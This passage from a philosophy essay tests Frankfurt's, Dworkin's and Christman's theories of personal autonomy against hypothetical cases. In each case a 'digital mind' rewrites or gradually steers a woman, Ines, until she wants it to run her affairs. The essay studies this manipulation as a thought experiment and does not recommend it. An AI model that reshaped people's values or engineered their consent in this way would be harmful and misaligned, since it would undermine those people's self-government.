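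Frankfurt still held this view in 2002, when he replied to John Martin Fischer, who argues that responsibility depends partly on a person's history. In the reply, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt says that a manipulator may provide someone with "a new character", and that she is then responsible for the choices to which that character leads. He argued that circumstances beyond our control form all of us, and that it is irrelevant whether those circumstances are natural forces or another person's designs. The encyclopedia calls this an internalist view and compares the freedom it describes to weight or shape, which an object has regardless of how it got them. For someone who thinks history matters, freedom is more like a sunburn, which has to come from the sun. Alfred Mele uses stories of people who wake up with someone else's values to argue against Frankfurt.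 Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, defends Frankfurt by arguing that nobody controls the character she starts out with.

Frankfurt's distinction between controlling someone continuously and giving them a stable character is plausible if the manipulator, his devil or neurologist, has ordinary foresight. A manipulator who can't predict what a character will do has to either keep intervening or give up control. A far more capable mind might not face that choice. It could work out which character would lead Ines to make every decision it wanted for the next thirty years, give her that character, and never intervene again. Her life would be the same as under continuous control, but Frankfurt would count her as a person only if she had been given the character and then left alone.

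He could reply that the difference is real, because the planner's Ines has her own reasons for what she does and the puppet has none. That seems right, but it shows only that there is someone who can be responsible. A theory of autonomy has to explain whether she governs herself when another mind selected her reasons because of what they would lead her to do.

Another problem is that Frankfurt does not say how often a controller must alter someone's character to turn them from a person into a puppet. The subject remains a person if the changes are rare and becomes a puppet if they are constant, but a shaper that rewrote Ines every New Year's Eve would fall somewhere between.

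### The objection from socialisation

Irving Thalberg, in *Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action* (1978), and Marilyn Friedman, in *Autonomy and the Split-Level Self* (1986), objected that social pressure can shape the attitudes from which a person judges her desires as much as it shapes the desires themselves. Thalberg asked why we should suppose that a person's higher-order attitudes show who she really is. A girl whose community teaches her to want a quiet domestic life will usually learn from the same teachers that it is good to want this. Watson made a similar point with the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to love the lives it assigns them. Those citizens might well have second-order volitions and act on them every day.

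This objection is separate from the regress, because someone could accept that satisfaction settles which of Ines's present attitudes represents her and still ask who put that attitude there. *Disputing Autonomy* treats the two main versions of the hierarchical approach as different responses to the regress, and only the version that Dworkin and Christman developed also takes into account how a person's reflection came about. Frankfurt declined to consider this because, as he told Fischer, society forms everyone's higher-order attitudes, so their social origin can't by itself disqualify them.

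That answers the objection in its simplest form, but Friedman made a further point that is harder to dismiss. She argued that criticism should run in both directions, and that a woman's lower-order feelings can show her what is wrong with her principles. Take a wife who sincerely believes that her place is at home but is persistently miserable there. On Frankfurt's account, if she sides with the principle, her longing to leave becomes an alien force, like the unwilling addict's craving. Friedman would allow that the longing might be more her own than the principle is. This matters for a partial rewrite. Suppose Ines endorses delegation but feels a pang whenever the digital mind chooses something for her. Frankfurt could treat the pang as a sign that she is not wholly satisfied, but if she decisively disowned it, he would side with her endorsement. Friedman would want to know what the pang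 was about, because it might show Ines something wrong with that endorsement.

But a shaper that can change a person's higher-order attitudes can usually change her lower-order ones to match, and then she feels no conflict between them. Thalberg and Friedman show that a person's approval may be no more her own than the desire she approves of. They do not say how to tell whether her approval is her own when the two levels agree.

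### The six cases

Ines passes Frankfurt's test if she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her to sign, and is satisfied with wanting this.

After the overnight rewrite, she meets Frankfurt's condition for autonomy, provided that the shaper was thorough. She remembers having prized her independence, but she no longer desires it, and only her present attitudes count. If the shaper installed the new desire and her endorsement of it but overlooked her dislike of being told what to do, she might soon be at odds with herself, and Frankfurt could deny that she was wholehearted. His theory can therefore rule out a careless rewrite but not a complete one. Many people would expect the reverse, since a complete rewrite preserves less of who she was.

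Frankfurt doesn't require Ines to approve of how she came to have her desires, so his account doesn't require the digital mind to install her approval of the rewrite. That approval could still help keep her satisfied with her will, because learning what the digital mind had done might otherwise have made her restless, and she would then no longer be satisfied.

Gradual steering resembles continuous control because the shaper keeps intervening for years. But the shaper supplies facts rather than producing her mental states directly, and her responses come from her own character, so she is not a marionette. For some months in the middle, she would probably half want to delegate and half not, and Frankfurt could not then say which desire was hers. By the end she has settled the matter and passes his test. She also passes after the designed upbringing, and more easily, because she has no earlier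 outlook that could leave conflicting desires behind. The designed upbringing is the closest case to the stable character Frankfurt described in 1975.

The unused power, like the dormant addiction, makes no difference to whether Ines acts of her own free will. Her ordinary twin passes Frankfurt's test because she has the same desire, the same endorsement and the same contentment. The test is therefore not so strict that most adults would fail it. However, the woman whose whole outlook the shaper wrote overnight also passes, so anyone who thinks she and the twin differ in autonomy will have to look for the difference outside the structure of their wills.

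### A desire locked in place

None of the six descriptions settles whether Ines could go back. Suppose the shaper also makes her desire irresistible. If she ever came to prefer running her own affairs, she would still find herself renewing the arrangement. For now she is glad of the desire and would strengthen it if it weakened. That is the willing addict's position. When she signs, she acts on a will she endorses, freely and of her own free will, but she lacks freedom of the will, because the desire would move her whatever she wanted her will to be. (An irrevocable contract would be another matter. It would take away her freedom to act on a change of heart, and Frankfurt holds that people can lose freedom of action while their wills stay as free as before.)

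Someone who thinks autonomy requires a free will can use this to criticise the locked rewrite, by asking whether Ines would act differently if her second-order volition changed. The same question applies to the unused power. Ines's will isn't free if the digital mind would step in the moment she turned against delegation, even though the power is never used. If it would let her stop delegating, the power doesn't make her will any less free.

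This protects Ines less than it seems to. The shaper does not need to lock her desire, because a woman who is satisfied with her will does not try to change it. It could also lock her endorsement instead, leaving her able to act on any desire she wanted to act on, but unable to want a different one. Whether her will would then be free depends on how to understand "could have done otherwise", which Frankfurt called "a vexed question" in 1971 and left open. On a conditional reading, her will is free because she would have had another will if she had wanted one. Watson's introduction gives the standard objection to this reading: I may be unable to raise my arm even if I would raise it if I chose to, because I may be unable to choose to. By that reasoning, Ines's will is not free, because she is unable to want a different one.

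Frankfurt's later work makes it harder to argue that the lock undermines Ines's autonomy. He came to think that people cannot help willing some of the things they care about most, and he called this volitional necessity. Buss and Westlund report that he believed being unable to will otherwise is compatible with governing one's own actions and is the best indication of where a person stands. His main example is love. A mother who could not bring herself to abandon her child, or even to want to, does not seem to lack autonomy for that reason. If the shaper gave Ines the same inability about delegating her affairs, and she was content with it, Frankfurt would have no ground for treating her differently from the mother.

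## Dworkin: endorsement that was reached independently

By Frankfurt's test, the woman whose outlook the shaper wrote overnight is as self-governing as her ordinary twin, because their wills have the same structure. Gerald Dworkin used the same two levels of desire, but he also considered what had influenced the higher level. He revised his view twice between 1970 and 1988, and the last two versions lead to different conclusions about Ines.

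### From a robbery to a formula

In *Acting Freely* (1970), published a year before Frankfurt's paper, Dworkin discussed a man who hands his money to a highwayman. The man wants to hand it over, since he prefers this to being shot. According to Dworkin, he still doesn't act freely, because he minds acting for that reason. On this account, a person acts freely when he acts for reasons that he doesn't mind acting from. This condition is even easier to engineer than Frankfurt's, because the shaper would only have to stop Ines from minding being moved by her desire to delegate, rather than make her want to be moved by it.

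Six years later, in *Autonomy and Behavior Control* (1976), Dworkin considered whether techniques for controlling people's behaviour differ in how they affect autonomy. His formula for autonomy was authenticity plus procedural independence. A person's desires are authentic if she identifies with them. She has procedural independence if no influence has made that identification alien to her. Dworkin kept both conditions in *The Concept of Autonomy* five years later.

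For Dworkin, a person identifies with a motive when she takes it into her picture of herself and sees herself as the kind of person who wishes to be moved that way. In *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, Christman argues that this notion is unstable. If identifying with a desire only means acknowledging it, a person can identify with a desire she is stuck with. If it means approving of the desire, she can't autonomously have any desire she disapproves of, so she would have to be perfect in her own eyes to be autonomous. This ambiguity doesn't affect Ines's case, because she both acknowledges her wish and approves of it.

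### Why Dworkin gave up identification

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin no longer required a person to identify with her desires. An envious man who wishes he were not envious could end the conflict between his two levels of desire either by getting rid of the envy or by coming to approve of it. Under the 1976 formula, his desires would be authentic either way. Dworkin thought it strange that someone could become more autonomous just by dropping his objection to a motive he had failed to change. Similarly, if Ines already has a slight wish to be looked after and dislikes this about herself, a shaper can delete the dislike and leave the wish alone.

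Samantha Vice's *Personal Autonomy: Philosophy and Literature* (1999) sets out other reasons Dworkin had. People can identify with a desire one week and reject it the next, but he was interested in global autonomy, which one can assess only over a long stretch of a life. He also thought a brainwasher interferes with someone's ability to accept or reject her motives, not with what she currently accepts.

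He therefore redefined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's higher-order preferences and values. The envious man can be autonomous while still hating his envy, if he can reflect on it and has some ability to do something about it.

Vice objects that someone can have this capacity and never get to use it. Her example is Isabel Archer, the heroine of Henry James's *The Portrait of a Lady*, who is intelligent and well-intentioned but falls under the control of a malevolent person. Isabel is autonomous by the 1988 definition, although she has little control over how her life goes. Vice also thinks Dworkin didn't need to give up identification to allow for changes of mind. A person can decide once which of her motives she accepts and stand by that decision for years without reviewing it every time she acts.

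Dworkin's point about brainwashing depends on how skilled the brainwasher is. Human brainwashers rely on exhaustion, isolation and fear, which damage a victim's judgment generally, so it was reasonable to treat that damage as the harm. In the overnight rewrite, the shaper changes what Ines accepts without impairing her judgment. Dworkin set aside this kind of interference when he argued for the new definition.

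### What procedural independence rules out

Dworkin accepted, as Frankfurt did, that outside influences shape everyone, so procedural independence can't mean that a person's motives have no source outside her. In 1976 he wrote that someone who did not choose her motives can still judge them later, by stepping back and forming an attitude towards them. Vice therefore reads procedural independence as a condition that excludes certain influences on a person's reflection but doesn't require her desires to have any particular origin.

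Dworkin's examples of influences that violate the condition include hypnotic suggestion, manipulation, coercive persuasion and subliminal influence. His 1976 paper also mentions deception and withholding relevant information. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* also includes "unacceptable social conditioning" and internal obstacles such as psychological disturbance. Ordinary upbringing doesn't violate the condition, and neither do influences that, in Dworkin's words, "promote and improve" people's critical faculties, such as a teacher showing a student how to spot a bad argument.

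Irving Thalberg, who had objected to Frankfurt on the ground of socialisation, argued that requiring procedural independence only restarts the regress. On Christman's reconstruction of the argument, each act of identification would need a further, independent one to make it autonomous. This is a problem if we establish independence by asking whether a person approves of her own approval. But Dworkin can reply that independence depends on what caused her approval, which an observer could investigate without appealing to any higher desire of hers. Christman also suggests avoiding the regress by adding a condition on identification that is not simply another higher-order approval.

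The reply works only if someone can say which causes are bad. Dworkin recognised this. He wrote that spelling out procedural independence involves distinguishing the influences that subvert reflection from those that improve it, and that the distinction must not be ad hoc, but he did not supply a principle for drawing it. His list of examples can't replace that principle because it includes "manipulation", which often just means influencing someone in a way that subverts her judgment. The list is still useful with human manipulators, since people mostly agree about hypnosis and subliminal messages, but a digital mind could influence Ines by methods that nobody has yet classified.

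### Three candidate principles

Suppose the digital mind refines how it gradually steers Ines. It still tells her only true things, but now it also gives her only sound arguments, which it raises when she is rested and calm. It teaches her statistics and how to notice when she is rationalising. It also knows which arguments, in which order, will lead her to want it to run her affairs. If it had wanted her to guard her independence more closely, it would have used a different order.

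*Deception.* If an influence subverts reflection when it deceives, this test does not count against the shaper, because Ines believes nothing false. Dworkin's remark about withheld information suggests extending deception to cover omissions, but the shaper need not omit anything important. On Monday it could present the best case for managing her own money, and on Thursday the best case against, correctly predicting that the later one would stay with her. It could even tell her at the start that it was trying to persuade her, and allow for her trusting its arguments less as a result. (It might be unable to announce its exact prediction to someone determined to defy predictions, but few people are so contrary.) People often leave out relevant information when they recommend things, so treating omissions as deception would also count against the ordinary twin, whose sister never mentioned her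 quarrels with her accountant.

*Bypassing reason.* On this principle, which resembles Mele's later account, an influence subverts reflection when it bypasses the person's reasoning. That explains what is wrong with hypnosis and subliminal influence, and it rules out the overnight rewrite. But Ines assesses every one of the shaper's arguments, so her reasoning isn't bypassed. She still ends up where it wanted because there are good arguments both for delegating and for running one's own life, and a sensible person may be swayed by whichever she hears at the right moment. The principle is also too strict if bypassing covers everything that influences people without argument. A girl who grows up on a fishing boat and loves the sea did not reason her way to loving it, but that doesn't mean her reflection was subverted.

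Dworkin's own wording suggests that an influence undermines independence when it weakens the capacity to reflect, since he contrasts subverting people's critical faculties with improving them. By this standard the shaper has benefited Ines, because she now reasons better than her twin. The principle also permits the overnight rewrite, which doesn't change her abilities. Narrowing the principle to her ability to reconsider this particular desire would not rule out the shaping either, because she can reconsider the desire whenever she likes, with more skill than before, and the shaper has already taken her doing so into account.

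Someone could combine the three principles and treat an influence as subversive if it fails any of them. That would rule out the rewrites but still permit the refined steering. The remaining objection to the steering is that another mind picked the conclusion. That concerns the shaper's plan and might not affect how well Ines reflects. Another woman could meet the same arguments in the same order by chance and think about them in the same way. Dworkin's condition concerns influences on a person's critical faculties, so a defender who wanted it to cover the steered Ines would have to add something about the influencer's purposes.

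### Choosing to be a slave

Dworkin's theory is content-neutral, meaning it places no limits on what an autonomous person may want. She can be "a tyrant or a slave, a saint or sinner", as he put it in 1988. He imagined a man who wants to act at the command of others, defines himself as a slave, and says his autonomy consists in being one. He thought this was coherent, and concluded that someone who opposes voluntary slavery can't appeal to autonomy and has to argue instead about what kind of life is fit for a person.

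Ines wants much less than slavery, so her wish to be governed doesn't count against her autonomy. Dworkin distinguishes procedural independence from substantive independence, which a person gives up when she lets others decide for her. The ordinary twin gives up some substantive independence when she signs her affairs over, but she does so with her procedural independence intact, and for Dworkin that is enough. (Oshana also requires procedural independence but thinks that autonomy takes more than this.)

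Dworkin's example of Odysseus is less extreme than that of the slave. Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he doesn't want to act on the desire that the sirens' song will arouse in him. Dworkin held that the crew limit his liberty but help him to shape his own life. A defender of Ines could compare her to Odysseus because she knows she handles money badly when she is tired. But Odysseus is restrained only briefly, to keep him from acting on one desire that he disowns. Ines is giving up most of her future decisions, including many she would have been happy to make.

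To remain autonomous after signing, Ines has to keep the capacity to reflect on her desires and change them, under the 1988 definition. Vice takes Dworkin's idea of self-government to include being able to put one's decisions into effect. Ines seems to keep both abilities if she can cancel the arrangement. If she can't, she could still change her mind, but that wouldn't change who runs her affairs.

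Dworkin had reasons for leaving content out of his account of autonomy. He argued that if autonomy ruled out living as God, a priest or the community directs, it would also rule out values such as loyalty, commitment and love. He also thought that people can give meaning to their lives in many ways and are unlikely to agree on a conception of autonomy that favours some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related reply to those who require substantive independence. If someone chooses freely, rationally and without manipulation to live under another person's authority, and we say that she isn't autonomous, we are reserving the word for lives that we find acceptable. Nuns and career soldiers could then lose their protection from paternalism merely because others dislike how they live.

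Vice argues that Mr Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, meets both of Dworkin's conditions and still fails to govern himself, and she concludes that the content of a person's values has to matter. Freyenhagen argues in *Autonomy's Substance* that, at least in a liberal society, it matters whether reasonable people could accept the values that an account of autonomy implies, not whether the account is content-neutral. Dworkin expected people who habitually examine their values to be suspicious of unquestioned authority, but he regarded this as a likely fact about people, not as part of what autonomy is.

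The reply in defense of unpopular lives applies only to people who choose without manipulation, so it is convincing for the twin but doesn't help with the engineered cases. If the content of a desire can never count against it, only procedural independence can distinguish chosen servitude from engineered servitude. It can do this for the cruder methods on Dworkin's list, but for subtler steering it needs the principle that he did not supply.

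### The six cases under two definitions

Dworkin still discusses procedural independence in the 1988 book, so one could add it to the capacity and bring the two versions closer together. The definition itself leaves it out, however. Vice cites Mele's remark that autonomy then seems a "wholly internal matter". Taken as they stand, the two versions give these verdicts:

| Case | 1976: authenticity plus procedural independence | 1988: capacity to reflect and to accept or change |
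|---|---|---|
| Overnight rewrite | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| Rewrite with installed approval | Not autonomous | Autonomous, unless she can't withdraw the approval |
| Gradual steering | Unclear without the missing principle | Autonomous |
| Designed upbringing | Unclear without the missing principle | Autonomous |
| Unused power | Autonomous | Autonomous, unless the digital mind would block a change |
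| Ordinary twin | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The two versions differ most clearly on the overnight rewrite. Ines identifies with her desire, but the digital mind produced that identification much as a hypnotist would, so she lacks procedural independence. By the 1988 definition, she is autonomous as soon as she wakes up, because she can reflect as well as before and could try to change her desire if her higher-order values opposed it.

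But the shaper may have supplied those values too. Vice quotes Joel Feinberg's point that people need some fairly settled convictions to reflect rationally at all. Iosa (2017), in *Autonomía personal y reflexión*, describes a similar difficulty in interpreting Dworkin. If a higher-order desire is just a fact about someone, agreement between her desires merely happens to her. If she forms it by reflecting, she needs standards, and Iosa argues that these can't be her own preferences, since those are what she is evaluating. Ines's capacity to reflect can work perfectly and still lead her back to the shaper's conclusion if she reasons from standards the shaper gave her.

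The two versions may also address somewhat different questions, since the 1976 formula can settle local autonomy, whereas the 1988 definition concerns global autonomy and leaves open whether this desire is Ines's own. A defender of the later definition can still say that the digital mind wronged her. Christman, drawing on Thomas Hill, distinguishes the psychological condition of self-government from a right to autonomy, and notes that others can violate the right without disrupting the condition. For example, parents violate their adolescent daughter's right in this way if they keep secretly buying her clothes and car before she can choose them. Similarly, the digital mind could violate Ines's right overnight and leave her self-governing in the morning. This plausibly describes what happened, but it doesn't settle whether to act on her signature.

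Installing Ines's approval of her desire as well doesn't restore her procedural independence. Christman describes a hypnotist who instructs someone to go on identifying with a desire even after she learns about the hypnosis, and he counts her as obviously manipulated. Ines is in the same position after the digital mind's full disclosure. Under the 1988 definition, she has the required capacity if she could ever withdraw her approval, even if she never does. If the shaper has made her approval permanent, she can ask whether to keep her desire but can only answer yes, and it is doubtful that she still has the capacity to change the desire.

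Even the 1976 formula does not necessarily disqualify an engineered desire forever. Vice points out that people sometimes make values their own after others have forced those values on them. If the overnight rewrite left many of Ines's other values alone, she might test her wish to delegate against those values over the next ten years, and against the advice of friends whom the shaper never influenced. Her identification with the wish might eventually count as independently reached, though Dworkin gives no way to tell when. This would be less likely if the shaper had also rewritten the values she was using to test the wish.

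Gradual steering is hard to judge under the 1976 formula. Ines draws every conclusion herself, but the shaper's timing takes advantage of her moods, which looks like manipulation. The refined version removes the bad timing and leaves her a better reasoner, so it is even harder to say what subverted her reflection. Under the 1988 definition, Ines is autonomous in both versions.

Whether Ines's designed upbringing left her with procedural independence depends on when social conditioning becomes unacceptable. Vice describes a subservient wife who identifies with her role only because nobody told her about alternatives, and thinks that she lacks procedural independence. If the digital mind hid other ways of living from Ines, she would lack it too. But it could have introduced her to many of them and still arranged her schools and friends so that she preferred the life she has. She would then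 be harder to distinguish from a woman whose parents raised her in their faith and told her about other faiths. Under the 1988 definition, Ines is autonomous because she can reflect on her desires as well as most adults.

The digital mind's unused power to intervene can make the 1988 definition stricter than the 1976 formula, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. The digital mind has had no influence on how Ines came to identify with her desire, so she meets both of the 1976 conditions. She normally meets the 1988 condition as well. But if the digital mind would intervene as soon as she turned against delegation, her will would not be free in Frankfurt's sense, and someone could argue that she also lacks the capacity that the 1988 definition requires. She would still meet the 1976 conditions, because her actual history would be the same.

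## Christman: whether the person would reject the preference on learning its history

Dworkin needed a principle to distinguish influences that subvert a person's reflection from those that improve it. John Christman has much less need for one, because he leaves the judgement about an influence to the person who underwent it. If Ines would object to how she came to want the digital mind to run her affairs, the desire isn't her own. If she wouldn't object, other people's distaste for her history doesn't count against the desire. Christman revised this idea over almost twenty years, including his view of which version of Ines is the one whose judgement counts.

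### The 1991 conditions

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman set out in *Autonomy and Personal History*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. She did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come about, or would not have come about, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
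3. Her self-reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Part of the first condition is hypothetical because people rarely watch their own desires form. For minimal rationality, Christman requires only that the person's beliefs contain no obvious contradictions and that her preferences be transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. He rejects the stronger requirement that she have objectively good reasons for her desire because he thinks it would disconnect autonomy from the decisions real people make.

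Christman defended leaving the verdict to the person by arguing that, whatever process his critics thought destroyed autonomy, he could imagine someone who autonomously wanted her choices formed that way. For her, the process would be an unusual means of getting what she wants. A mild example is a woman who hires a hypnotist to cure her fear of flying. The defence works for her because she wanted the hypnosis before it began, but it wouldn't work if the hypnotist had given her that wish.

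The overnight rewrite fails the 1991 conditions. Ines slept through it, so we have to imagine her watching. The woman who went to bed that evening prized her independence and would have fought the change. Installing her approval as well doesn't help the shaper, because she would have fought that too. (A devious shaper might install the approval a minute before the desire, so that she would have welcomed the desire by the time it formed. But the approval is also an attitude with a history, and it fails when we apply the same conditions to it.)

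This assumes that we ask Ines while her desire is forming, which is the natural way to read "resist". One could also read the conditions as applying to someone who looks back later. Christman compared his view with Robert Young's, on which a person is autonomous if she still identifies with a desire after learning how her socialisation produced it. Christman objected that conditioning, as in his hypnotist example, could make her identification survive that knowledge, so he clearly didn't mean to count Ines as autonomous after the rewrite with installed approval.

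### Forty small steps

If the test depends on whether the person would resist while her desire is forming, a shaper can succeed by changing her slowly. Suppose we could measure how much weight Ines gives to directing her own life on a scale from 0 to 1, and she starts at 0.9 (the numbers are invented). The digital mind steers her for forty months with true remarks at well-chosen times, and the weight falls by 0.02 a month until it reaches 0.1. She would resist only a monthly fall above 0.05, so she never resists, however carefully she pays attention. But the original Ines would have refused the whole change if the digital mind had offered it to her at once, since the total fall of 0.8 is sixteen times the largest step she would accept.

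One could reply that attending to a process means considering all of it, so Ines should compare each month with the start. By the third month she has lost 0.06 and would object. But this assumes that her tolerance stays the same, and she will presumably mind the loss less as she comes to care less about directing her own life. Suppose the total loss she would accept starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.02 with each month of steering.

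| Month | Weight on self-direction | Total lost | Loss she would now accept | Loss the original Ines would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Each month she can look back over the entire change and find it acceptable. She also meets the other two conditions, since nothing inhibits her reflection and her preferences are consistent in any given month. They conflict with the ones she had three years earlier, but if that counted as irrational, no one could rationally change their own mind.

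A better reply is that Ines should consider the plan as well as the drift. She would have resisted at once if she had learned in the first month that a digital mind was leading her towards a weight of 0.1, but she might not have minded if she had learned it in month thirty-five, with the weight down to 0.2. The 1991 conditions don't specify when we should imagine her finding out or how much she learns, and the verdict depends on both.

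### Mele's objections and Christman's reply

Mele's main objection concerned what happens after a desire has formed. Weimer (2009) points out in *Beyond History* that, on the 1991 account, a desire that developed autonomously would always remain autonomous. Mele's counterexample is an addiction specialist who, after careful reflection, deliberately develops an irresistible desire for heroin so that she can experience addiction directly. Later she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and that she should get rid of the desire immediately, but she can't. She is then stuck, against her own judgement, with a desire she developed autonomously.

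Mele therefore distinguished between autonomously developing a desire, autonomously continuing to have it, and being autonomous about how it influences one's actions. He proposed a further necessary condition for autonomously continuing to have a desire. A person autonomously has a desire during some period only if, in that period, she could shed it or doesn't rationally judge it best to shed it. The specialist fails this condition. Ines meets it even if the shaper has made her desire impossible to shed, because she never judges it best to shed it.

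Mele also noticed that Christman required only that the person be rational when reflecting on how her desire developed. Christman told him in correspondence that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present too. That requirement might exclude the specialist, whose desire for heroin conflicts with her considered judgement. But Mele did not think that a conflicting desire always reduces autonomy. He described a sprinter who hears a shout at the starting line and briefly feels a weak desire not to run. Spectators have played pranks on her before, so she has a policy of ignoring such shouts, and she runs. The passing desire doesn't seem to make her less autonomous in wanting to run. Ines would easily meet a requirement of present rationality, since her desires and beliefs fit together at least as well as most people's.

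In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, his reply to Mele, Christman extended the account beyond desires and admitted that two problems remained. One was that hypothetical conditions are "notoriously problematic", because irrelevant accidents could affect what happens in the imagined situation. For example, Ines might have resisted her growing wish to delegate if she had examined it on a day when the digital mind had just booked her on the wrong train, but that would reveal little about whether the wish was hers.

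The other problem was that people's attitude to a trait can differ from their attitude to how they acquired it. Christman said that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques his crotchety old teacher used. A pupil who resisted those techniques at the time was resisting the development of her playing, so her love of playing would not be her own under the first of the 1991 conditions. That is hard to believe.

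### The conditions of 2009

Christman's later solution was to have the person accept or reject the trait rather than its history. She still has to know the history, because it may change what she thinks of the trait. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman imagines someone who discovers that she is a devoted revolutionary only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, a memory she had suppressed. If the discovery would make her disavow her devotion, her autonomy is in question. But someone who thinks her upbringing was too restrictive can still accept the character it gave her.

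He developed this into five conditions in *The Politics of Persons* (2009). Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes them in full. They concern a person's basic values and commitments, and in outline they are:

1. *Competence.* She can form effective intentions on the basis of the value.
2. *Capacity to reflect.* She can reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
3. *Informed reflection.* We imagine her reflecting on it at length, over a variety of conditions, in light of an adequate description of how she came to have it.
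4. *Non-alienation.* She would not then feel and judge that it has no place in "an acceptable autobiographical narrative organized by her diachronic practical identity".
5. *No distortion.* No reflection-distorting factors constrain the reflection that we imagine.

A person's diachronic practical identity consists of the values and commitments that last over time and by which she understands her life and decides what to do. Alienation involves both a judgement and a feeling. For Christman, someone alienated from a trait feels constricted by it, as though by an external force, and wants to reject it, change it and resist its effects. Not being alienated from a trait is an easier condition to meet than wholeheartedly endorsing it, since a person can view a trait with irony, or wish it were milder, without wanting to be rid of it.

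The distorting factors Christman lists are drugs that prevent settled concentration, torture or intimidation that keeps someone from considering alternatives, and an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions. He describes such factors in general as guaranteeing a particular result from a person's self-appraisal.

Christman requires more than the capacity to reflect, which was enough for Dworkin in 1988. A woman who unthinkingly acts on motives she would find unacceptable on reflection isn't autonomous. An unwilling addict isn't autonomous either, however well he understands his life, so Christman adds that an autonomous person must be able to alter the traits she is alienated from.

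Under the 2009 conditions, the present person does the reflecting. The value Ines placed on her independence before she went to bed matters only through what she now remembers and still cares about. Weimer argues that this makes the account vulnerable to cases of two people with the same psychology and different pasts, because their present mental structure determines how they would respond. The account can distinguish two such people only if they would react differently to their different histories.

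This makes the overnight rewrite harder to judge than it was under Christman's 1991 theory. The digital mind gave Ines a desire and her endorsement of it but didn't change her view of people who tamper with other people's minds. Christman also has her examine one part of her character at a time, so she can judge the new desire by values the digital mind didn't change. If she would want to be rid of the desire after learning what happened, it isn't her own. If she would be furious about the method but glad of the result, like the pianist, the desire is her own.

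### A woman who knows everything and is content

In the rewrite with installed approval, the shaper has removed this uncertainty. Ines thinks over its full disclosure and is content, with no wish to repudiate anything. She can act on her desire and reflect on it, and she has an accurate account of its history. The 2009 conditions can exclude her only if something distorted her reflection.

None of the factors on Christman's list distorted Ines's reflection. She is sober, nobody is intimidating her, and her education taught her to ask questions. The only remaining candidate is the approval that the shaper installed. If Christman counts that as a distorting factor, he has to explain why, because it works in Ines as inherited attitudes work in everyone else. A woman who grew up among people who trusted doctors, for example, will probably approve, on reflection, of her own trust in doctors. To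 say that the shaper's influence distorts reflection but a family's doesn't, Christman would need an independent account of which origins are bad. But he could then apply that account directly to the desire, and how Ines would react to her history would no longer matter.

If the approval the shaper installed in her doesn't count as a distorting factor, she meets all five conditions. The shaper would then have made her autonomous with respect to the desire by interfering with her more.

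Quante raises a similar difficulty about hypothetical reflection in general. The standards for it must come either from the person's own psychology or from general assumptions that seem plausible to everyone else. If they come from her psychology, she may fail to feel alienated when an observer thinks she should. Christman can attribute this to a disturbing factor, but then that factor, rather than her non-alienation, determines whether she counts as autonomous. If the standards come from general assumptions, the account may lose the connection to her own personality and life that it was meant to capture.

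Christman's general description of distorting factors may let him call Ines's self-appraisal distorted, since the shaper guaranteed its result. But many ordinary attachments also guarantee a result. A father who reflects on his devotion to his daughter will still be devoted afterward. According to a review of *The Politics of Persons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Christman accepts that some commitments define people so completely that it would be unrealistic to require the ability to reject them. So a guaranteed result can't be enough for distortion. Christman would have to add that someone guaranteed it deliberately or by illegitimate means, and he would again need an account of bad origins.

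A defender could say instead that Ines isn't reflecting in light of her history if she would approve whatever the history was. If she would still approve after learning that the digital mind had rewritten her out of spite, or had mistaken her for someone else, then her history makes no difference to her approval. This reply has the advantage of ruling out a crude installed approval without a theory of bad origins. However, the digital mind could install a more discriminating approval. Ines might reject a desire that came from spite or error but accept one from a system that would choose for her at least as well as she would. The six cases assume that the digital mind is such a system, so her approval would be responding to a true and relevant fact.

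Christman doesn't let outsiders decide whether a person's preferences are autonomous, because he wants a conception of autonomy that suits liberal politics, in which a government is legitimate only if autonomous citizens can endorse its principles. If officials could dismiss a citizen's values because of where they came from, she might lose her part in endorsing those principles. Christman therefore calls his test "purely subjective". He concedes that people often misunderstand themselves, and cites evidence that they credit their successes to their own character and blame their failures on circumstances. But he distinguishes two reasons for letting a person speak for herself. She may know her values better than anyone else, or it may be her place to say what she is committed to. Poor self-knowledge undermines the first reason much more than the second.

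This is a good argument for hearing Ines out, but a weaker one for thinking the desire is her own, since we might owe her a hearing even if a shaper had written everything she would say.

### Variety, description and the life story

The 2009 conditions contain three further requirements that might exclude her. One is that the reflection we imagine must take place over a variety of conditions, and Christman explains that its results should be similar each time. This partly answers his own worry about accidents. If Ines were content only when she was tired, or only while the digital mind was listening, she would fail this requirement. But a thorough shaper would have made her contentment more stable than that. Changing her circumstances shows how firmly she holds an attitude, but a person can hold an implanted attitude as firmly as any other. To reveal that an attitude was implanted, we would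 have to imagine her reflecting without the installed approval, and it is doubtful that her verdict then would express who she now is.

Christman also requires the description of her history to be adequate, but only minimally, meaning that it should fit the accepted evidence and known causes. More than one description can meet that standard. The digital mind could tell Ines that it had relieved her of a need for control that was wearing her out. A friend could tell her that the digital mind had erased her attachment to independence while she slept, without asking. Both accounts might be accurate, and someone could react very differently to each. Which one she hears matters less once the digital mind has installed her approval, because it can prepare her for any accurate account.

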